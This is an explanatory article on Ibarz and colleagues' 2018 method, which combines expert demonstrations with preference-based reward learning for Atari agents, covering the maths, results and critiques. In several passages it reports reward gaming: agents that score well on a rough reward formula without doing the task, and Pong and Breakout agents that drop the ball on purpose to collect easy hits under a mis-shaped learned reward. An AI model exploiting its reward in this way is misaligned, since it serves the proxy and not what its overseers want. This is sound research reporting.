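# Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari (Ibarz et al., 2018)

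## What two ways of teaching an agent does the paper combine, and why?

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, combines two methods for teaching a computer program a task when nobody can write down a formula for success. Both methods were published in 2017. One learns from recordings of an expert doing the task, and the other learns from many judgments about which of two short snippets of behavior is better. The researchers used the combined method to train programs to play nine Atari video games with the score hidden from them.

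### Reinforcement learning in one game

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. In Pong, for example, the agent moves the right-hand paddle against a computer opponent. It wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own (Farama Foundation, *Pong*).

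*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) set up the problem in the form that later Atari work inherited. The agent observes the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and converted to greyscale. It picks an action, such as "up" or "down", and the emulator repeats that action for four frames. Each decision is called an agent step, and there are 15 steps per second of play. After each step, the agent receives a reward of +1 if the score rose, −1 if it fell, or, nearly always, 0 because it stayed the same. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

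An agent has to consider more than the next reward, because a well-placed shot in Pong may take seconds to produce a point. Training therefore aims to maximize the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. Ibarz and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a point that arrives 60 agent steps (four seconds) from now counts as 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, of a point. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew Q exactly could follow the best policy by taking the action with the highest value in each situation.

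Nobody knows Q in advance, so Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it, and named the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. The training rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here s′ is the next situation. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best next action. The gap between the two sides is the temporal-difference error, and each update adjusts the network to reduce this error. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, since consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently. In their Pong tests, random play averaged −20.4 points, a human expert −3 and DQN 20.

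All of this depends on the score, and many tasks don't have one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to say which. Designers can settle for a rough formula, but the robot then often learns to score well on the formula without doing the task well.

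Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari because every game keeps score, which gave them a true reward for measuring how well the agent played. They covered the score display with a black box so that the agent could not read it. For a task without a score, such as a robot scrambling eggs, they would have had to judge success by eye. With the score, they could replace the human judge with a simulated labeller, a program that compares snippets of play by their true reward, which let them run far more experiments than they could have with people. They also considered the games hard enough to need neural networks and among the most varied test environments then available.

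### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy plays the game and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its rewards come from a second neural network, the reward model, which estimates reward from what is on the screen. In the second, a person compares pairs of clips from the agent's recent play and marks the left or the right one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The third trains the reward model to match the answers collected so far, and the policy then learns from the updated estimates. At the start, the agent acts at random and the reward model is untrained.

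An Atari clip lasts 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds. Contractors compared the clips in pairs, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation. They were asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people were much more consistent when comparing.

A preference label contains no number, though, and the policy needs one at every step. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R₁ for the sum of the reward model's estimates over the 25 steps of the first clip, and R₂ for the same sum over the second. The model assumes that the labeller prefers the first clip with probability

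$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat{P}[1 \succ 2] + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}[2 \succ 1] \right)$$

where (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the labeller chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" drop out.

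If the reward model's estimates sum to 0.8 for the first clip and 0.3 for the second, the difference is 0.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), about 0.62, that the labeller prefers the first. Both papers assume that one answer in ten is chosen at random, which changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.05, or about 0.61. If the labeller chooses the first clip, the loss is −log 0.61, about 0.49. If the labeller chooses the second, the loss is about 0.94, and the update moves the two sums closer together; repeated updates of this kind would eventually reverse their order. The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is confident and the labeller makes a mistake. With a difference of 10 between the sums, one wrong answer would produce a loss of about 10 under the plain formula. With the allowance, the loss can never exceed −log 0.05, about 3, which limits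 how much a single mistake can change the reward model.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding a constant c to the estimated reward of every step doesn't change it. Both sums rise by 25c, which multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, e^(25c). With c = 0.1, the sums in the example become 3.3 and 2.8, and the probability is still 0.62. So no number of labels on clips of equal length can establish whether a step in which nothing happens is worth 0, 0.1 or −0.1.

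Whether this does harm depends on the task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a small maze in which every step gives the agent a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though the preference probabilities are unchanged. This happens because the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. In an endless task, the constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to every action value (100c at γ = 0.99), so it doesn't change the agent's choices. In both Atari papers, the games were effectively endless because the agent got no signal that a life or a game was over. Christiano and colleagues withheld these signals because they leak information about the task, but doing so also makes the free constant harmless. Ibarz and colleagues then fixed the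 zero by convention, rescaling the reward model's output every 100,000 agent steps to have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 over the labelled clips.

The Bradley-Terry formula has remained in use since the Atari experiments. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common choice for learning rewards from clip comparisons, and reward models for language models use it too. The formula still leaves the reward's zero level undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons can recover scores only up to an added constant, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that in a language-model reward model the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately.

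A more basic doubt about the formula is whether people judge clips by summed reward at all. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding at the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it swerves to avoid a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher sum, because the scrape loses points and the crash would come after the clip ends, but most people would prefer the second. They proposed that people respond to regret, meaning how far the play falls short of the best available decisions, and found that this predicted real people's choices better. A follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suggests why the older assumption works as well as it does. If labellers judge by regret, the trained network approximates how much worse each action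 is than the best one, and using the exact quantity as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

The method worked well, within limits. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward with 700 labels per task. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each. Simulated labels brought the agents close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong. In the racing game Enduro, random driving almost never overtakes a car, but the labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, so the agent trained on human labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning. With human labels the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post on the same work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in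 Q\*bert and Breakout. That seems too harsh for Breakout, where Christiano and colleagues' agents reached 20 to 50 points on simulated labels, compared with about 1 for random play.

The more telling tests used tasks that had no score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip.

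### Learning from demonstrations

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced the second method, DQfD, which builds on DQN. The researchers recorded every screen, action and reward while a human player played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times. Their agent could see the score, unlike the one in the 2018 paper.

DQfD first pretrains the network on the expert's demonstrations alone. The agent then starts to play, and its own experience goes into the replay buffer alongside the demonstrations. When the buffer is full, new experience overwrites the agent's oldest steps. The demonstrations stay permanently and get a bonus that makes them more likely to be sampled.

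The agent learns mainly from two kinds of loss. A further term keeps the network's weights small, so that it does not just memorise a small set of recordings. The temporal-difference losses, which come from DQN with later refinements, push the network towards values that satisfy the Bellman equation, both one step and several steps ahead. If the network values an action at 2.0, the action brings no reward, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 2.1, then the one-step target is 0.99 × 2.1, or about 2.08, and the update raises the 2.0 slightly.

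The large-margin loss does the imitating. For a situation s in which the expert took action a_E, it is

$$J_E = \max_{a}\left[\, Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a) \,\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where the margin ℓ is zero for the expert's own action and a fixed positive number for every other. Hester and colleagues set it to 0.8, Ibarz and colleagues to 1. Take a margin of 1, an expert action that the network values at 2.0, and a best alternative at 1.6. The alternative counts as 2.6 after the margin, so the maximum is 2.6 and the loss is 0.6, even though the network already ranks the expert's action first. The loss reaches zero only when the expert's action leads every other by at least 1.

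Training needs both the temporal-difference loss and the large-margin loss. A recording shows what happened after the expert moved the paddle up, but not what would have happened after moving it down. The network's value for "down" is therefore a guess, and it may be far too high. Because the Bellman target takes the maximum over all actions, temporal-difference training alone would spread such overestimates to earlier situations. The large-margin loss keeps the guessed values below the value of the action the expert took. With only the large-margin loss, nothing would tie the values of successive situations together, and the agent could not go on to improve by reinforcement learning once it began to play.

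### What each method lacks

Imitation learning trains a policy only to copy the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues wrote that it cannot significantly exceed human performance, and it requires a human who can do the task, not just recognise when it is done well. The expert who recorded their demonstrations, a professional game tester, averaged −8 over three games of Pong and won none of them, so even a perfect copy would lose. In tests by Hester and colleagues, pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in all 42 games, and its Pong average of −20.4 matched the figure Mnih and colleagues had reported for random play. Full DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14 of the games, but it also learned from the game score.

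Preferences can replace that score without limiting the agent to the labeller's own skill, but they carry very little information. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, or about 1.6 if ties are as likely as either choice. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 labels an hour and estimate that these yield a few hundred bits per hour of human time. Demonstrations provide much more. An hour of play contains 54,000 agent steps, and each records a choice among 18 actions, worth at most 4.2 bits. Players hold the same action for many steps, so the true total is far below the product of those two figures, but even a much smaller total would exceed what preferences provide in an hour.

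Preferences are also only as informative as the clips being compared, and early in training the clips show an agent that cannot yet play. This hardly matters in some games, such as Pong, where even random play hits a few balls. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, an untrained agent dies repeatedly without scoring. A labeller who compares two such clips can only call a tie, and ties give no information about later parts of the game. More labels would not solve this, and neither would a perfect reward. The agent that Hester and colleagues trained on the true score without demonstrations averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge during its best stretch, against 4,638 with them. Ibarz and colleagues therefore start the policy from demonstrations, so that the first clips already show some of the game, and then use preference labels to improve it beyond the expert's level.

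## How does the combined training work, and how well did the agents play?

DQfD's temporal-difference losses require a reward for every step, including those in the demonstrations the policy starts from. The reward model can't supply useful rewards until someone has labelled some clips, and the clips aren't worth labelling until the policy can play a little. Ibarz and colleagues therefore pretrained the policy twice, once before the first labels and once after.

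### The training protocol

For each game, training runs as follows:

1. An expert records demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues reused the recordings of Hester and colleagues, three to nine playthroughs per game, lasting between 12 minutes in total (Breakout) and 84 minutes (Q\*bert).
2. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone for 20,000 batches.
3. The policy plays the game. A program draws 500 pairs of clips at random from this early play, and the labeller compares them.
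4. In some runs, the program adds 1,000 automatic labels.
5. The reward model trains on all these labels for 50,000 batches.
6. The policy trains on the demonstrations again for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
7. The main loop repeats 500 times. The policy plays and learns for 100,000 agent steps while the reward model stays fixed. The labeller then compares new pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trains for 6,250 batches on the labels collected so far.

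In step 2, the reward model outputs small random numbers, so the temporal-difference losses contain no information about the game. The policy therefore learns by imitation, which is enough to produce the first clips. By step 6, the rewards are informative, and the policy can learn values that fit them before the main training begins.

The replay buffer doesn't store rewards. Each time the agent draws a batch from it, the current reward model computes the rewards for those steps. Correcting the reward model therefore also changes what the agent learns from old experience, including the demonstrations.

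The program also uses the demonstrations to train the reward model, by generating automatic labels. Each of the 500 pairs in step 3 contains two clips of the agent's early play. The program matches each clip with a randomly chosen demonstration clip and records the demonstration clip as better, without anyone looking at either. These labels can be wrong, for instance if the expert loses a life in the chosen clip, but they are never ties, which makes them useful in games where points are rare. Automatic labels make up two-thirds of the reward model's data at the start of a full run and 13% at the end.

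In the earlier version of the method, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and used the disagreement between them to choose which clips to show. Ibarz and colleagues found that this did no better than choosing at random and slowed the reward model's training, so they used a single reward model and random pairs of clips. They also found that rescaling the reward model's output mattered for stability, and they arrived at the standard deviation of 0.05 by trial.

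Hiding the end of each game from the agent gave it less reason to avoid ending the game. In every game except Pong, the simulated labeller therefore penalised the end of a game, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons.

The full schedule uses 6,800 labels, 500 from step 3 and 6,300 from the main loop. Labelling slows as training continues, from roughly 53 pairs per iteration to about 5. At 750 labels an hour, labelling takes about nine hours in total. The main loop lasts 50 million agent steps, or nearly 39 days of continuous play. The labelled clips contain at most 340,000 steps (6,800 pairs of 25-step clips), equal to 0.7% of the main loop's total.

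### What the demonstrations added

The main experiments compared four setups: imitation learning alone, preference labels alone, demonstrations with preference labels, and demonstrations with both preference labels and automatic labels. Each setup that used labels had three runs on each of four schedules, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. Nearly all the labels came from the simulated labeller.

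Demonstrations made the largest difference in games where a beginner rarely scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on preference labels alone made no progress. In Hero, more labels did not help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the shortest label schedule beat agents with the full schedule and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement.

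In Q\*bert, the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered about as much as the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues' DQN agents scored 5,800 on the full schedule without demonstrations, and 14,000 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Christiano and colleagues had used a different algorithm, A3C, and reached 13,000 with 5,500 simulated labels and no demonstrations. A3C also scored higher than DQN in Beam Rider (10,000 against 3,000) but lower in Enduro (0 against 1,600).

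Enduro is also the game where demonstrations lowered the agents' scores. The expert averaged 641 points, while agents that learned from labels alone scored 1,600. Agents with both demonstrations and automatic labels scored 1,200, and extra labels no longer helped. The large-margin loss pulls the policy towards the expert's actions throughout training, even though the expert plays worse than the agents. Hester and colleagues saw the same pattern with the true reward, where DQfD scored 1,930 and the same kind of agent without demonstrations scored 2,200.

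Automatic labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The training depended on them in Private Eye, where demonstrations with ordinary preference labels did worse than imitation alone. Automatic labels lowered the score in Breakout, which Ibarz and colleagues blame on the quality of the demonstrations. A strong player tunnels through the wall of bricks and lets the ball bounce around behind it, but the expert never did this.

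Ibarz et al. also estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. To compare games, they scaled the scores from 0 (random play) to 1 (the best result in any setup). With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 preference labels, the lowest final score across the nine games was higher than the median final score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The setup with demonstrations amounts to 4.5 hours of labelling plus an average of 37 minutes of recorded play, compared with nine hours of labelling for the setup without them.

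"Half" is an average over very different games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no number of labels tested could replace the demonstrations. In Pong, a few simulated labels were enough with or without demonstrations. The hours are also hypothetical, since a program did most of the labelling. Nor is an hour of an expert player's time interchangeable with an hour of a contractor's.

### The scores

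The table gives average scores on the full schedule. Ibarz and colleagues report figures for preference labels alone in six of the games.

| Game | Preference labels alone | Demonstrations, preference labels and automatic labels | DQfD on the true reward | Demonstrator's average | Demonstrator's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 | 19,844 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 | 79 |
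| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 | 803 |
| Hero | – | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 | 99,320 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 | 34,900 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 | 0 |
| Private Eye | – | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 | 74,456 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 | 99,450 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 | 101,120 |

DQfD trained on the true reward did better in seven of the nine games, but the scores are not directly comparable. DQfD received the true reward at every step, whereas the labels covered less than 1% of the other agents' experience. Ibarz and colleagues argue that a fair test would hide the reward from DQfD in 99% of its steps, and that it would then play very badly. The DQfD scores also come from earlier experiments by Hester and colleagues, who trained for 200 million steps and reported the best stretch of 3 million. The learned-reward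 agents trained for 50 million steps, and their scores come from the end of training.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that simulated labels may simply let the agent reconstruct the game's own reward. On that view, the right benchmark is DQfD with the true reward, and agents trained on the learned reward usually do worse than that.

The gap is widest in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. The agents never learned to surface in any setup. Each new game started immediately after the last, so an agent that stayed down received only the small penalty for the end of a game, and the extra time it spent shooting enemies made up for that. Preference labels also failed to convey how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few enemies, because the label is the same whether the preferred behavior is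 slightly better or much better.

### The headline claims

Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which their method beats imitation learning. In the abstract they report seven. In the results they report every game except Private Eye, which makes eight, and say that in six games the advantage held in every condition. In the discussion they tie the figure of seven to about 1,000 labels. The counts can all be right if they refer to different amounts of feedback.

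Imitation scores were easy to beat in most of these games. The pure-imitation agents of Hester and colleagues averaged 3.5 points in Breakout and 135 in Enduro. Private Eye was the exception: they averaged 43,048 points, and the combined method beat that only with automatic labels.

The abstract also reports "strictly superhuman" play in two games, Pong and Enduro. The comparison is with the tester who provided the demonstrations and averaged −8 at Pong. Still, the agent's score of 19 is close to the maximum of 21, so it is good at Pong by any standard. Breakout should also count by the same comparison, since the agent scored 85, while the tester averaged 38 and had a best score of 79. Ibarz and colleagues leave it out, perhaps because scores there varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered tunnelling.

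In all three games, agents trained on preference labels alone scored at least as high as agents that also had demonstrations. So the superhuman results support learning from preferences much more than they support combining preferences with demonstrations. The combination matters most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where it raised the agent's score from zero to 3,000 points, about a tenth of the expert's average.

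### Would better use of the demonstrations have helped?

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers questioned keeping the demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently, because the expert might play badly. As a partial remedy, Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the large-margin loss during training. This raised scores in Enduro, which supports the reviewers' concern, but lowered them in games that depend on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. No single schedule for phasing out the loss suited every game.

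Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) make a stronger version of the criticism in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, arguing that the large-margin loss is why the agents often scored far below the demonstrator. Hester and colleagues' figures suggest that it isn't the main reason in every game. With the true reward and no demonstrations, Hester and colleagues' agents scored 20,694 in Q\*bert and 5,401 in Beam Rider. These scores were almost the same as with demonstrations and still far below the expert's, so the main limit in those games was the reinforcement learning itself.

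Another reviewer asked whether people's time would be better spent recording more demonstrations than labelling clips. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained with half of the demonstrations scored about the same as those trained with all of them. They did not test many times more demonstrations, or demonstrations from a stronger player.

Demonstrations also made training brittle. The researchers once accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames. This mismatch reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that rely most on demonstrations. Their attempts to make the agent more robust hurt its performance.

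### Later methods

A week before the 2018 NeurIPS conference, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) reported an average of 35,410 points on the game without any human demonstrations. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them by reloading a saved game state, and explores from there with random actions. A neural network then learns from the best runs. With some hand-coded knowledge of the game, such as the player's position and number of keys, the average rose to 469,209. The method solved the exploration problem, but it used the game score, so it did not address the problem of a missing reward.

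Brown, Goo and colleagues hid the game's reward during policy training. Their method, T-REX, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model on 12 recordings of poor play, ranked from worst to best. It then trains a policy on the learned reward without further labels. The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games.

They also compare T-REX with the combined method. T-REX scored higher in Q\*bert (32,346 against 14,000), Breakout (221 against 85) and Seaquest (747 against 500), and lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Pong and Hero. They say the combined method used only 3,400 labels, but the scores they quote come from the 6,800-label schedule. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking. T-REX scored 0 in Hero, and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge even with human recordings. T-REX trains its policy from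 scratch, so a better reward did not help it find its way through a maze.

The full sequence of imitation, preference labels and reinforcement learning also works in a modern 3D game. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues pretrained an agent on 9,875 hours of human play in the console game *Bleeding Edge*, then used simulated preferences to train it to head consistently for one of three exits. They built the reward model on the agent's own network, and it predicted over 90% of preferences correctly after training on about 100 comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model in 2018, training became unstable. One likely reason for the different results is that the later agent had already learned to interpret the screen from thousands of hours of play.

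*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) extends the idea behind automatic labels. It describes training on demonstrations first and preferences second as the standard approach, citing Ibarz and colleagues. Its alternative, LEOPARD, ranks demonstrations above everything the agent does throughout training, whereas the 2018 automatic labels covered only the agent's early play. With simulated feedback, LEOPARD beat two other ways of combining demonstrations and preferences in all four environments tested. This ranking assumes that the agent never outperforms the expert, which would have been false in Enduro.

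The same assumption appears in language model training, where expert-written answers serve as demonstrations. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe a method that always treats the expert's answer as preferred to the model's own. They call this reasonable if the expert data are good.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested such pairs on a small language model, using 4,000 answers written by GPT-5.1 as the demonstrations. They used DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model won only 46.9% of decided comparisons against the original, no better than chance. Training the model to imitate the demonstrations first brought its win rate to 79.0%, and DPO then raised it only to 82.0%. Their own method reached 85.8%. Like LEOPARD,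 it keeps comparing the demonstrations with the model's latest outputs during training.

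## Why did people's labels often work less well than simulated ones?

A program produced nearly all the labels behind these scores. Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on labels from people, but only in the setup with demonstrations and no automatic labels. They hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. For each game and label schedule (6,800 or 3,400 labels), they did one run with human labels and three with the simulated labeller.

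Human labels beat simulated ones only in Beam Rider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in the other five games. The Pong result is surprising because a few simulated labels were enough to master the game, but with human labels the agent was still improving significantly when the number of labels doubled.

Single runs are weak evidence, especially in Breakout, where scores varied widely even with simulated labels. The contractors also compared new clips less often, about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million agent steps, while the simulated labeller did so every 100,000 steps. The reward model therefore lagged further behind the agent's current behavior. The paper doesn't consider this delay as a cause.

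### Four possible causes

Ibarz et al. (2018) consider four possible causes of poor performance: the reward model may fit the labels badly, the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward, the labeller may make mistakes, or the labeller may want something other than a high score. Only the first two can affect runs with simulated labels, because the simulated labeller ranks clips by the true reward and makes no mistakes. The human runs used the same networks and training, so a gap between human and simulated results points to labelling mistakes or to a labeller who wanted something other than a high score.

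To check the reward model's fit, Ibarz and colleagues compared its loss with the lowest loss possible. The best prediction for a tie is 50%, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If half of all pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.35. The loss stayed fairly close to the minimum in Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50% to 100% above the minimum in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro.

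The Enduro figure makes the reward model look worse than it is. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point. The simulated labeller then prefers the higher-scoring clip, where a person would probably call a tie. The reward model didn't reproduce those preferences, but it did learn to give crashes lower reward, and the agent learned to drive well.

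The second check compared learned and true reward directly. After training, the researchers froze the policy and the reward model, summed each reward over stretches of 25 steps (one clip) and 1,000 steps (67 seconds), and plotted one sum against the other. The points lie on a straight line if the two rewards differ only by scale and an added constant. With simulated labels, the points fell reasonably close to a line in most games, especially over 1,000 steps, which largely rules out a badly fitted reward model.

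In Enduro, human labels also produced a well-aligned reward model. In Q\*bert, the model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its total reward over 1,000 steps still agreed with the score. Hero showed a similar pattern. The human-trained models failed to align with the score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the three games where human labels led to clearly worse play. The plots are somewhat biased towards the simulated labeller, because its points come from the best of several runs, which also had automatic labels, while the human points come from the only run available.

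### What a comparison leaves out

Even a perfect labeller conveys the size of rewards poorly. Comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing a clip worth 10 with one worth 100. To learn that the second gap is larger, the reward model needs labels for pairs that link the values in between, such as 11 against 50 and 50 against 100.

A labeller who never errs can make this worse. Knox and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. An error-free labeller who ranks clips by summed reward puts the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't learn which action is better from these labels, however many we collect. A labeller who makes more mistakes when two clips are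 close in reward would reveal more, because the rate of conflicting answers depends on how far apart the rewards are.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked how well the simulated labels match a person's when two clips have nearly equal scores, such as 23 and 24 points, or 2,000 and 2,003. The Q\*bert results suggest that people do miss such small differences, but that this does little harm over longer stretches of play.

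### Mistakes in the labels

Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the simulated labels to test whether people's labels worked less well because people made mistakes or because they wanted something different. The contractors had mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and errors at those rates made little difference in most games. The training already allows for one random answer in ten, which probably helped.

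Montezuma's Revenge was the exception, with significantly lower scores. Points are so rare in this game that most pairs are ties, so a small number of labels provide nearly all the information. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are true ties and the labeller gets one pair in ten wrong, ties included. About 90 ties would then be labelled as preferences, as many as the correct preferences from the other 100 pairs.

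Labeling mistakes explain part of the result in Montezuma's Revenge but not much in Breakout or Pong. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but the reward model learns a consistent bias as part of the task.

### Rewarding the wrong steps

The contractors had consistent biases. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

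The labelers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior, even though rewarding exploration might be expected to help in games where points are rare. One likely reason for these pits is that the reward model receives only the last four frames, so it can't distinguish the agent's first trip down a corridor from its hundredth.

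These are all cases of reward shaping, which means rewarding apparent progress toward the goal as well as the goal itself. Ibarz and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that people are bad at it. The labelling instructions may also be partly responsible. Christiano and colleagues, whose instructions they followed, had told labellers that good play in Breakout means to "hit the ball with the paddle", and listed this before breaking blocks. They also called any clip that shows the agent dying "definitely bad". A contractor who rewarded hitting the ball and penalized dying could have been following the instructions. This doesn't explain Pong, where the instructions mention only getting the ball past a paddle.

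Shaping had helped in the earlier experiments. In Enduro, labellers who gave credit for progress towards overtaking taught the agent to overtake. In a simulated robot task called Ant, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and human labels significantly outperformed simulated ones. The effect of shaping seems to depend on whether the agent can keep collecting the reward for a step without going on to the goal. In Enduro, a car that keeps gaining on the traffic eventually passes it, but an agent in Pong can hit the ball indefinitely without winning a point.

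### Does the simulated labeller weaken the case?

Another NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the simulated labeller "really detracts from the argument of learning on environments with no reward". The reviewer couldn't tell whether the human results reflected inexperience or whether people are bad at comparing clips, and worried that the method would be of little use if people are bad at it. The reviewer kept the rating at weak accept after the rebuttal.

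In six of the nine games, people's labels worked about as well as simulated ones or better, so the method doesn't depend on a labeller who can read the score. People's labels worked less well in the other three. Departing from the Atari score is not a failure in itself, because when a task has no score, the labeller's wishes define it, and someone might reasonably want an agent that dies less often. But a labeller who rewards ball contact presumably doesn't want an agent that drops the ball on purpose. The labels failed to convey what the labellers wanted, and without a score the developers could have discovered this only by watching the agent play.

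Every human run also started from demonstrations, so we can't tell from these runs what people can teach by comparison alone. Christiano and colleagues' earlier experiments are better evidence. On most Atari games, they found human labels similar to simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as useful as 40% fewer simulated labels. They suggested the gap came from labelling errors, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. Their backflip experiment had no existing score to reconstruct.

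Simulated labels are still standard in this research. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a program to label clips in their benchmark tests and describe this as common practice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only simulated labels in its main experiments and reports trouble with crowd-sourced human labels. It suggests this may be because labellers in a crowd want different things, which a single reward model has difficulty representing.

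### Do people judge clips by summed reward?

People don't always judge a clip by adding up a reward they have in mind, although splitting the problem into mistakes and different wishes assumes they do. In a study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's summed reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

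The main alternative to the theory that people choose by summed reward is that they choose by regret, the shortfall from the best available play. Knox and colleagues tested both theories on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rules and rewards of a small delivery game. Random guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.69. Summed reward reduced the loss to 0.62 and regret to 0.57, so neither predicted people's choices well. Assuming regret also led to near-optimal play more often when labels were scarce, though both assumptions led to it with enough labels.

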